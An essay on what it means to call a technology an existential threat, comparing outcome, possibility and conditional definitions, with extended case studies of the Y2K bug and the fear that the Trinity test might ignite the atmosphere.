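# Is a technology an existential threat only if catastrophe follows? Outcome, possibility and conditional definitions of existential risk

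## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

The sentence "this technology is an existential threat" links a technology to the end of humanity, or to the loss of most of what humanity's future could hold. Scientists, philosophers and journalists have said this, or something close to it, about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, molecular nanotechnology (the still hypothetical engineering of machines the size of bacteria or smaller) and, most often now, artificial intelligence. A version of it was the motion at the 2023 Munk debate on AI. People who argue over the sentence often disagree about how strong a claim it makes, as well as about facts such as what the technology would do and who could stop it, but they mostly think of their disagreement as factual. The sentence can be read in at least four ways, which differ in strength.

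Calling a technology an existential threat can mean that it *will* cause a catastrophe. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design early American nuclear strategy, seems to have believed this about nuclear weapons. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) repeats a report that he called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that nobody would survive it.

A weaker claim is that the technology *could* cause the disaster. In the same note Bostrom cites an estimate, attributed to President Kennedy, that the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chance of extinction must have been lower, since a war might leave survivors. No war came, but that does not refute the claim that the bomb could end humanity. Reporting on AI also uses "could". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to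 some researchers*, wrote that people in the industry think AI could wipe out the human species within the decade.

A technology is a conditional threat when it probably *would* cause the disaster if people built it and left it unchecked. Bostrom treats nanotechnology roughly this way. Self-replicating robots the size of bacteria could eat up the biosphere, and they looked easier to develop than a defence against them, so Bostrom expected a period in which the technology would have to be kept out of the wrong hands. No such robot existed in 2002, and he did not predict that anyone would release one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also frame their question conditionally. They ask under what conditions AI could contribute to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent human disempowerment, without assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI with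 the full range of human abilities) will ever arrive.

Finally, the sentence can mean that the technology *already makes* a disaster more likely, perhaps without ever directly causing it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a thing an existential risk factor, a situation or event that raises the probability of catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one, though it may not be an existential risk itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to AI that exists now or soon will. A tool that made false warnings of missile attack more common would be a risk factor, even if it never hurt anybody on its own.

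Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, one person may say that AI is an existential threat, meaning that it would probably kill everyone if companies built it without safeguards, while another denies it, meaning that companies will not be so careless. The two could agree about every fact and still argue. The claims also need different evidence. A physicist who shows that some mechanism of destruction is impossible refutes "will", "could" and "would if" for that mechanism. A safety law that works makes "will" false but does not refute "would if". Testing whether a technology is a risk factor requires comparing the world that has it with a world that lacks it.

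Adding a hedge such as "may" does little to clarify which definition of "threat" is meant. For example, the headline of Brumfiel (2026), *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, can be read in two ways. If a threat is anything that could destroy humanity, "may pose a threat" means that it may be that AI could destroy humanity. If a threat is only something that will destroy humanity, "may" expresses ordinary doubt about the future, and the phrase simply means that AI could destroy humanity.

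### Three definitions and their verbs

The most cited definitions come from two Oxford philosophers. Bostrom, who seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this context, defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or severely limit, for good, what that life could become. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) changed the verb, defining an existential risk as one that "threatens" either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a severe and lasting loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened this to "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and used "existential catastrophe" for the destruction itself.

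The three more or less agree on how large the loss must be. Extinction qualifies, and so does an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A disaster from which humanity eventually recovers does not qualify, however many people it kills. Bostrom's examples of such disasters include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague but requires the loss of the greater part of humanity's potential. The exact wording is still open to dispute, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys a range of rival definitions.

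The wording is much looser about likelihood. The 2002 definition uses "would", which is conditional. Bostrom rates risks by scope, intensity and probability, but the definition fixes only scope and intensity, so a risk is existential if its bad outcome would be global and terminal, whatever its probability. The abstract of the same paper uses "could", describing existential risks as threats that "could cause our extinction". "Threatens" is harder to pin down than either. A storm heading for a town threatens it, even if the storm later turns out to sea. But people also say that a debt threatens a firm when they fully expect the firm to go under. Defining an existential risk as one that threatens something is also circular for anyone who looks up the term to find out what an existential threat is.

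Bostrom's 2002 paper states that some subjective probability of the bad outcome is enough for a risk, even if it later turns out that there was never any objective chance of it. So Bostrom, at least, almost certainly did not mean "will". But one-line definitions can be repeated without the text that explains them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) repeats Ord's phrase almost word for word in a list of terms, alongside a general definition of risk that includes likelihood but sets no minimum.

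### Catastrophe, risk and threat

Much of the confusion comes from conflating existential catastrophes, risks and threats. An existential catastrophe is an event. An existential risk is a chance of that event; Greaves defines it as a risk of an existential catastrophe. An existential threat is a source of that chance, in this case a technology. The 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks calls this a "risk source", meaning an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with others.

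In ordinary English, "risk" can mean an event, its cause or its probability. *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates these senses with smoking: lung cancer is a major risk for smokers (the event), smoking is a major health risk (the cause), and the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50% (the probability). In a fourth, more technical sense, a risk is a probability multiplied by a measure of the harm, such as the number of deaths. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds the same four senses in writing about AI.

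The ambiguity matters little for tobacco. Millions of people have smoked, so there is good evidence that smoking kills and how often, and no one concludes that cigarettes are harmless because one smoker died at ninety in a road accident. But there is only one humanity, and if it survives a technology, there will be no record of others that did not. That makes it much more tempting to judge the threat by the outcome.

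Specialists also sometimes write "existential risk" when they mean an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes an example from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who modelled pandemics that might start from laboratory research. They assumed that each such pandemic had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They almost certainly meant that one in ten thousand would end humanity, but taken literally, the phrase means that one in ten thousand would carry some danger of doing so. Beard and colleagues, who spotted the problem, thought the literal reading implausible because any global pandemic carries at least a tiny danger of extinction. The two readings could differ by orders of magnitude, which would change a calculation of how much to spend on prevention. Convergence Analysis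 also noticed that Bostrom's "classes of existential risk", which run from human extinction to the later ruin of a civilisation that had good prospects, are catastrophes rather than risks.

The event can unfold slowly. Ord takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause collapse through many smaller disruptions that wear down institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock triggers it. If a catastrophe can happen this way, it is harder to distinguish a technology that causes it from one that only makes it more likely, but the event is still clearly distinct from the chance of it.

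### Judging before and judging after

Suppose two roommates get equally drunk and drive home separately on similar routes. One happens to kill a pedestrian, and the other gets home without incident. The second drive did no harm if we judge it *ex post*, by what happened and everything that followed from it. But the two drives were equally dangerous *ex ante*, given the probabilities before anyone knew the result.

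The case comes from an article in the science magazine Nautilus, which notes that criminal law punishes the driver who killed someone much more severely. Philosophers call the difference between the two drivers resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out. Institutions have not settled how much it should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), American courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, prescribes equal punishment for at least some attempts and completed crimes. That disagreement is about blame. Whether the drive was dangerous is an easier question, and hardly anyone would say the answer depends on whether the driver got home safely.

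Ord opens *The Precipice* with a similar case in which the stakes were far higher. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while an American warship dropped depth charges around them. The political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough for a launch on any of the three other submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Although nothing happened ex post, Ord thinks that ex ante the world came precariously close to a nuclear strike and very likely to a full-scale war, and that the outcome depended on where one officer was stationed. Ord concedes that nobody knows precisely what would have followed if Arkhipov had said yes, since the captain might have backed down anyway, so the danger was real but its size is uncertain.

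An ex ante judgment needs probabilities, which come in two kinds. Evidential probability is how likely a claim is, given the evidence someone has at a given time. It changes as evidence comes in, and two people with different evidence can rightly assign different probabilities to the same claim. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave. If you cannot tell whether a lion lives there, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters to your decision, even though there is no lion. Objective chance is a feature of the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if nobody has ever examined it.

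Objective chance and evidential probability can differ. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled this out, so the objective chance was always zero, although the evidential probability before the test was not. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because of what people knew at the time.

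Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If a technology brings a 1% chance of losing a future worth 100 units and changes nothing else, it lowers expected value by one unit, even though nothing is lost in 99 cases out of 100.

### The strong claim

Under an outcome definition, the strictest use of the word "threat", a technology is an existential threat only if it causes an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe never happens, the technology was never a threat, and those who called it one were wrong. A possibility definition requires only a real chance of catastrophe, so a technology that nearly caused one also counts as a threat.

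There is a case for the strong claim, despite the drunk driver example. One reason is that a possibility definition is easy to satisfy. If Beard and colleagues are right that any global pandemic carries some tiny chance of extinction, and if any chance is enough, then every global pandemic is an existential threat and the label no longer helps us tell threats apart. Defenders of a possibility definition therefore have to set a minimum probability, which an outcome definition does not need, and they will have trouble finding one that is not arbitrary.

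It also fits one strand of ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. The person is uncertain, but there is no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. "Risk" in everyday speech has a strong objective component, and ignorance alone does not create risk. By the same reasoning, one might conclude that if AI never destroys humanity, there was never a threat and people just did not know they were safe. But an adder can poison people, and walkers are right to avoid one even if it never bites. The grass snake example therefore supports only the requirement that a threat involve some real chance of harm.

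Determinism might close that gap. Suppose the laws of physics and the exact state of the world today fix everything that will happen. Then, as Greaves notes, the actual future always has a chance of 1 at the level of microphysics, and any other future has a chance of 0. At that level, an adder that never bites could not have bitten, so a possibility definition based on such chances becomes equivalent to an outcome definition. Greaves thinks the definition should not rely on microphysical chances. We usefully say that a fair coin has a one-half chance of heads whether or not physics is deterministic, and theories of human and political behaviour might include a nonzero chance of nuclear war in 1962 in the same sense.

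## Defining the threat by what happens

Defining an existential catastrophe by its outcome is a serious option even without determinism. Under what Greaves calls Candidate Definition 3.1, an existential catastrophe is an event that "brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value" of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies depends on how much value is actually lost in the end because of it, regardless of how bleak the prospects looked when it happened.

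Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if all humans died painlessly right now. This includes humans' effects on other animals but excludes the pleasures of aliens we don't affect. Because the measure is a difference between two futures, we can talk about a fraction of that value without first defining a world of zero value.

The definition is simple and needs no theory of probability, so it avoids the question of whose probabilities to use. It also makes the classification a fact about the world, which appealed to one commenter in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). The paper proposed defining catastrophe by the loss of expected value. The commenter objected that expected value is subjective, whereas a threat of extinction does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

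Candidate Definition 3.1 has only part of this advantage, because it still contains the word "value". The same commenter pointed out that Christians might count proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax as an existential catastrophe. Two people could agree about every future event and still disagree about whether one of them was a catastrophe. But their disagreement would be about what is good, and what anyone believed or expected at the time would be irrelevant.

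### What the definition costs

One problem with an outcome definition is that nobody can apply it with certainty when it matters. Suppose a regime uses AI to take over the whole world and its control looks permanent. People living through the takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if the regime collapsed thirty years later and humanity recovered. Greaves also gives a version with numbers, in which the dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humans die out. On an outcome definition, that takeover is only "probably" an existential catastrophe, with a probability of around 99%.

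This uncertainty seems tolerable. Doctors often do not know whether a wound is fatal, but that is not a reason to redefine "fatal".

More strangely, an outcome definition can count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. The help changes which people are later born, and a century later, one of the effects is a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under the definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe because it caused the loss of most of the future's value.

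MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, use a drive to the supermarket to show how an ordinary act can affect who is born and who dies. The drive slightly delays other drivers, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can determine which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a delay can lead to the birth of a different person. Everything that person does, including having children, then traces back to the drive. One trip may not change who is born, but it has a significant chance of doing so, and if it does, the effects multiply. Some of the new people will cause fatal car accidents, and others will prevent them.

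Greaves is not sure that the road-crossing verdict is a fault. Although it sounds odd, it does not distort anyone's decisions. Nobody can foresee the chain of causes, and refusing to help is just as likely to lead to disaster, so the verdict would not oblige anyone to spend a fortune keeping pedestrians and helpers apart.

Someone who does find it a fault might answer that the help *caused* a catastrophe without *being* one. This answer relies on what Greaves calls the intrinsicality requirement, that only what goes on within an event can make it a catastrophe. The requirement works fairly well for ordinary disasters. The Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because what we mean by "the tsunami" includes the deaths. But even ordinary disasters raise doubts about the requirement, since the harm that COVID-19 did to schooling and the economy over the following years seems relevant to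 how bad the pandemic was.

The requirement fails for existential catastrophes because it excludes the standard examples as well as the road crossing. If everyone died in a single week, the deaths would be terrible, but extinction differs from other disasters because all the centuries that would have followed are also lost, and those lie outside the event. A coup that establishes a permanent world dictatorship might be over in an afternoon, but nearly all of the harm would fall on people not yet born.

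Another repair tightens "brings about" so that an event counts only if the route from it to the loss is predictable, or would survive small changes in the starting conditions. This includes extinction and excludes the road crossing. But a predictable loss is one that was probable given what someone could have known beforehand, so the repair brings back the probabilities that the definition was meant to avoid. Greaves thinks that anyone who makes this repair might as well define catastrophe by lost expected value. She still lists the pure outcome version as a reasonable alternative, and its drawbacks seem acceptable for a definition of *catastrophe*.

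### Why the strong claim does not follow

Greaves points out that existential risk remains an ex ante notion even if we define existential catastrophe entirely ex post. So if an event is an existential catastrophe only if the loss occurs, it does not follow that a technology is an existential threat only if the loss occurs.

The definition of catastrophe divides possible futures into those that contain one and those that do not. We do not know in advance which future will occur, so we assign probabilities to all of them. The existential risk is the total probability of the futures that contain a catastrophe. Whether a future counts towards this total depends on what happens in it, but the total does not depend on which future actually occurs. Similarly, a crash is fatal only if somebody dies, but a road can have a high risk of fatal crashes even during a week when nobody dies on it. So if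 a certain kind of AI takeover would probably destroy most of the future's value, making such a takeover less likely reduces existential risk, even if no takeover ever happens.

The strong claim requires the further premise that a source of risk is a threat only if the risk comes true. Candidate Definition 3.1 does not include this premise, and Greaves does not argue for it.

Defining an existential threat by its outcome gives odd results. A bicycle bell would be an existential threat if it delayed a couple by a moment and so led, through a chain of births, to a permanent tyranny. The definition would also exclude the hydrogen bomb if nobody ever detonated one in war.

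Before the outcome is known, it makes little practical difference whether someone accepts the premise that a technology is an existential threat only if catastrophe follows. Someone who accepts it can say that a technology has a 10% chance of being an existential threat, while someone who rejects it can say that the technology poses a 10% existential risk, and a regulator should respond to both in the same way. The premise matters later, if no catastrophe has happened and people ask whether the warnings were right. Even then, it allows a final verdict of "not a threat" only once the technology can do no more harm, so it does not yet allow that verdict for nuclear weapons, which have not ended humanity but still exist.

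### The Year 2000 bug

Disasters that people prevent are the obvious test of the strong claim. The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, is unusually well suited to it because many organisations faced the same problem on the same known date, and some prepared far more than others. It was not an existential risk, though a minority expected "The End Of The World As We Know It".

The Y2K problem arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. Loeb (2024) explains in *What to Know About the Real Y2K Problem Before You Watch Y2K* that a computer calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would subtract 50 from 99 in 1999 and correctly get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. Such results could produce nonsense data or stop the system.

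The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending on the bug at $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, concedes that the evidence for them is poor. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he was hardly neutral, but he gives many specific examples of problems the work found. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing with a reactor's computers in 1998, and the reactor shut down. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

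The Y2K bug caused hundreds of failures, but few of them mattered much. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film. Thomas lists fifteen reactor shutdowns in four countries, and a botched repair that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst case he describes, more than 150 pregnant women in Britain received wrong results from screening tests for Down's syndrome because the software had miscalculated their dates of birth. The error came to light only when a health visitor noticed how many babies with the condition were being born. Judging a threat by its outcome requires knowing the outcome, which was difficult even here. The Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere, but it also warned that nobody had much incentive to report failures. On an official international website,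 32 countries recorded no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

Almost everyone agreed that the New Year had been quiet, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. According to the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, advocates of the repairs took the lack of breakdowns as evidence that the money had been well spent, while critics called the effort a wasteful policy failure. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's Y2K council, testified that he did not know "a single person working on Y2K" who thought they had not avoided a major risk of systemic failure, Newsday reported twenty years later. But in a survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

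The survey appears in the main sceptical account, *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist Quiggin (2004). Quiggin was a sceptic both before and after the date, and he argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, and neither suffered noticeably. He also argues that people could have foreseen this. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that about 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. Quiggin concludes that for most systems it would have been enough to "fix on failure", meaning to wait and repair whatever broke.

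These are good arguments, but the evidence is mixed. The extrapolation from 1999 comes after years of repairs, so it supports stopping the work in mid-1999 better than never starting it. Italy may also have done more than Quiggin suggests. Thomas quotes figures that put its 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. And The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* argues that software patches distributed worldwide protected those who had not prepared. Quiggin replies that if free-riding worked so well, Australia should have tried it too. That is a fair point about Australia's budget, but somebody had to write the patches, so not everyone could have free-ridden.

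The danger from the Y2K bug seems to have been much smaller than many people feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, to fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 cut the predicted rate to 0.001%. Still, Quiggin always made an exception for critical systems that depended on exact dates, and the reactor and missile tests suggest that some existed. The most likely answer is that the bug would have caused serious local failures if nobody had repaired anything, and that a general collapse was never likely.

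Both sides of the Y2K argument still cite Italy, patches and chip failure rates, because they want to know what would have happened without the repairs. If a threat were real only when the disaster occurs, as the strong claim holds, the argument should have ended on 1 January 2000. In *Y2K*, written for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind since. He blames the lack of any serious evaluation, and does not treat the quiet night as having settled the matter by itself.

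The strong claim also implies that no threat can ever be averted. The Senate committee called its report "Crisis Averted" and judged that the threat had been "very real". Under the strong claim, if the repairs prevented a catastrophe, there had never been a threat. The practical consequence, as Loeb, a historian of technology, said in an interview for KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), is that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

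### Lucky escapes

A defender of the strong claim could weaken it to say that a technology is a threat if it would have caused the disaster without the effort to stop it. This definition covers disasters averted by a successful repair, but not those averted by luck. Nobody had put Arkhipov aboard the submarine B-59 to veto its captain, so no safeguard deserves much of the credit for the outcome. If the danger that day was real, it was because things could easily have gone differently.

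The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) called companies that had skipped Y2K work and suffered nothing "plain lucky". That might be true of one company, but it is much harder to believe of a large part of the 23 million small businesses in the United States, many of which were unprepared and few of which reported trouble. When so many of those who run a risk come through unharmed, the risk was probably small. Humanity, like a single company, cannot tell from its own survival whether it was safe or lucky.

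In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, a commenter who was asked to name a past existential catastrophe, or something close to one, suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano. On one disputed account, it left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. Another commenter, judging from the present world, doubted that most of the future's value had been lost. As a judgment about catastrophe this seems right, since humanity recovered. But if the account is true, it would be perverse to say that the eruption never threatened the survivors. An outcome definition therefore works well for judging whether Toba was a catastrophe but badly for judging whether it was a threat.

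### A threat as a prediction

The best defence of the strong claim is that some people who call a technology a threat are making a prediction, and judging it by the outcome would hold them to what they say. Quiggin's account of the overspending on Y2K shows why someone might want that. A manager who proposed waiting for things to break would have got modest credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, possibly in court. Proposing to check everything carried almost no risk, because the manager could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. If "threat" means only some chance of disaster, the absence of a disaster never counts against the person who used the word, and people who sell remedies have good reason to use it freely. Thomas, who sold some of the remedies, admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated.

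To judge a prediction fairly, we need to know what it claimed. People who said civilisation would collapse on 1 January 2000 were wrong, and Quiggin, who predicted a non-event even in countries that had done little to prepare, was right. But according to Loeb, by the last months of 1999 most people in government and the IT industry expected disruption no worse than a winter storm, and they were right too. Many of them had also called the bug a serious threat, meaning that it would do great damage if nobody fixed it. A quiet night after years of fixing doesn't test that claim, but Chrysler's experiment with its clocks was a better test.

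The defence therefore works for people who say that something "will" happen. Von Neumann reportedly said that nuclear war was certain, and it is fair to point out that none has come. But he set no date, so nobody can yet say for certain that he was wrong, and if he had been right that there would be no survivors, nobody could have confirmed it. Predictions given as odds are even harder to check. The estimate attributed to Kennedy made peace at least as likely as war, so the peace that followed does not show that it was wrong.

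## Defining the threat by what could happen

A possibility definition has to specify what kind of chance counts. For Bostrom, subjective probability is enough, because people have to decide on the basis of what they know. His example of the cave and the lion shows this. In a footnote, he calls this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle and warns that stronger versions, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, easily become simplistic.

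Bostrom uses "subjective" to refer to our best current estimate, not to every passing fear. This estimate, which he suggests picturing as the odds in a betting market, is close to evidential probability. By this standard, a full-scale nuclear war is an existential risk as long as we can't rule out that it would exterminate humankind.

The hardest case for Bostrom's view is his own example of the first atomic test, because the disaster people feared was physically impossible. If he is right, a technology can be an existential threat even if it could never have caused that disaster.

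### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to discuss how an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might work. They also considered a second kind of bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world.

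In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, described what happened next. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the runaway reaction had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions exaggerated the danger.

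Compton remembered being horrified. He said it would be "the ultimate catastrophe", and that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking it. But he and Oppenheimer also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Nautilus reports that they decided to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk.

Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski work on a more detailed calculation at Los Alamos. Bethe said that everything was "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. That morning he worried instead that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. But when the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the leaders of the wartime research, had expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

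Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose it. Wherever they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic plausible reaction. Even under these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away as they swerve past other nuclei, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. They concluded in the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to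 be started", whatever the temperature.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" described as disquieting that the margin of energy losses over gains shrank as the temperature rose. At around a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature, and a further cooling process would have widened the margin. Even so, the last page admitted a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. It called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

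In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that nothing could make the Earth's air or oceans sustain a spreading nuclear detonation. A detonation could spread through the oceans only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do and a bomb of twenty million megatons set it off.

### Conflicting dates and odds

Popular accounts disagree about when the physicists did their calculations. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) dates the Konopinski and Teller report to some six months before the test. Jason Matheny, as director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, made the opposite mistake, writing that the calculations came only after it. Both errors probably stem from the 1946 report, since that is the document people can read. By Bethe's account, the physicists did calculations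 in 1942 and again at Los Alamos before the test, and Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. Matheny concluded that we should assess the risks of new technologies beforehand, which is good advice, but the Trinity physicists are a poor example of failing to do so.

The odds are even less reliable. The best-known figure, three in a million, and the "ultimate catastrophe" remark both come from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, seventeen years after the scare. In the usual version, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the calculated figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. When a physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had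 been "no chance whatever". He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and that the idea was still "spooking in his mind". The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability.

Matheny also wrote that "by one account" Fermi put the chance as high as 10%, but he did not say whose account. Bethe, who was there, said that Fermi never believed it. At the other extreme, a commenter on the online post *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* guessed that the physicists' estimate was far below one in a trillion. Another replied that the physicists might have thought so but had no right to such confidence, because some of their measurements were wrong even though their answer was correct.

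These numbers deserve little weight. The evidence suggests that Teller's question was open for a short time in 1942, that the best-informed physicists then thought ignition close to impossible, and that the more careful among them allowed a small chance that they were wrong.

### Was there a risk?

Bethe's answer, that there was no risk of igniting the atmosphere, is correct if risk means objective chance. But it could not have guided anyone when Teller first raised the question, because nobody had yet done the calculations. It also implies that a team that ignored Teller and skipped the calculations would have run no risk either, though most people would call that team reckless.

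Evidential probability implies that there was a risk, which was greatest between Teller's question and Bethe's calculation. How much risk remained by July 1945 depends on how far the physicists could trust their own work.

Ord thinks the Trinity physicists had less reason to trust their ignition calculation than they supposed. He compares it with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. He says Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons, while the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* puts the estimate at about six. The bomb produced about 15. Its designers had assumed that only one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the supposedly inert lithium-7 contributed even more energy. The designers had spent much longer on their calculation than the Trinity physicists spent on ignition, and they knew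 more about fusion. Ord argues that a group deciding whether to risk everyone's life should have less than a 1% chance of a major error in its calculations, and he doubts that the Trinity physicists met that standard.

The comparison is only partly fair. The Bravo designers wanted an accurate prediction of the yield, whereas the ignition team exaggerated every danger it knew about, so an error of a factor of three might not have mattered. But the Bravo designers overlooked an entire reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions gives no protection against an unknown one. The last page of the 1946 report more or less concedes this. Teller conceded something similar in October 1945, when he told Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air but that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. He was promoting the hydrogen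 bomb, so the contrast suited him. Still, a small evidential probability seems to have remained on the morning of the first test.

Whether that justified the test depends on what the physicists stood to gain. In 1942 they had a chance of beating Hitler to the bomb. By the time of the test, as Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* points out, Germany had already surrendered. A risk worth taking in a race with the Nazis might not have been worth taking once the race was over, even if the risk was the same size. On the objective answer, the risk was zero, so the question of whether it was worth taking doesn't arise.

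### If almost anything is possible

One objection to the evidential answer is that evidence rarely, if ever, rules anything out completely. A reader of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued in discussing Trinity that we can never be certain something is impossible, because new evidence can overturn any empirical belief. But then we can't be certain that a new model of toaster won't end the world through some unknown physical process, and the toaster is an existential threat if any subjective probability is enough.

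Bostrom does not apply his criterion that strictly. He leaves supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes off his list of ways the world might end because they seem too unlikely. He says that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, although he could hardly have been certain of that. Yet he counts the possibility that humanity commits collective suicide by mistake as an existential risk, even though he considers it extremely unlikely. He seems to be using a probability threshold without saying what it is.

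The simplest repair would be to state a probability threshold. Regulators already do this under the name *de minimis* risk management: they rank possible harms, ignore those below a set level and analyse the rest. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, say that the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to do so explicitly, in the 1960s. A threshold would exclude the toaster, but any particular number looks arbitrary, and small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and a technology could destroy humanity in twenty different ways, each with a chance of one in 20,000. A regulator who checks them one at a time will ignore all twenty, even though their combined probability is about one in 1,000, ten times the threshold.

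A regulator could apply the threshold to the technology as a whole, but would then have to decide what that includes. Suppose a single test carries a three in a million chance of catastrophe, and a country plans a thousand tests. If the chances are independent, the programme carries a risk of about 0.3%. The chances of igniting the atmosphere would not be independent, because the uncertainty was about the laws of physics. If one bomb cannot ignite the air, an identical one can't either, so tests after the first would add almost no risk. Accidental launches are different, because a missile crew that reads one false alarm correctly may still misread the next. The regulator therefore can't apply the threshold until someone has worked out which risks accumulate.

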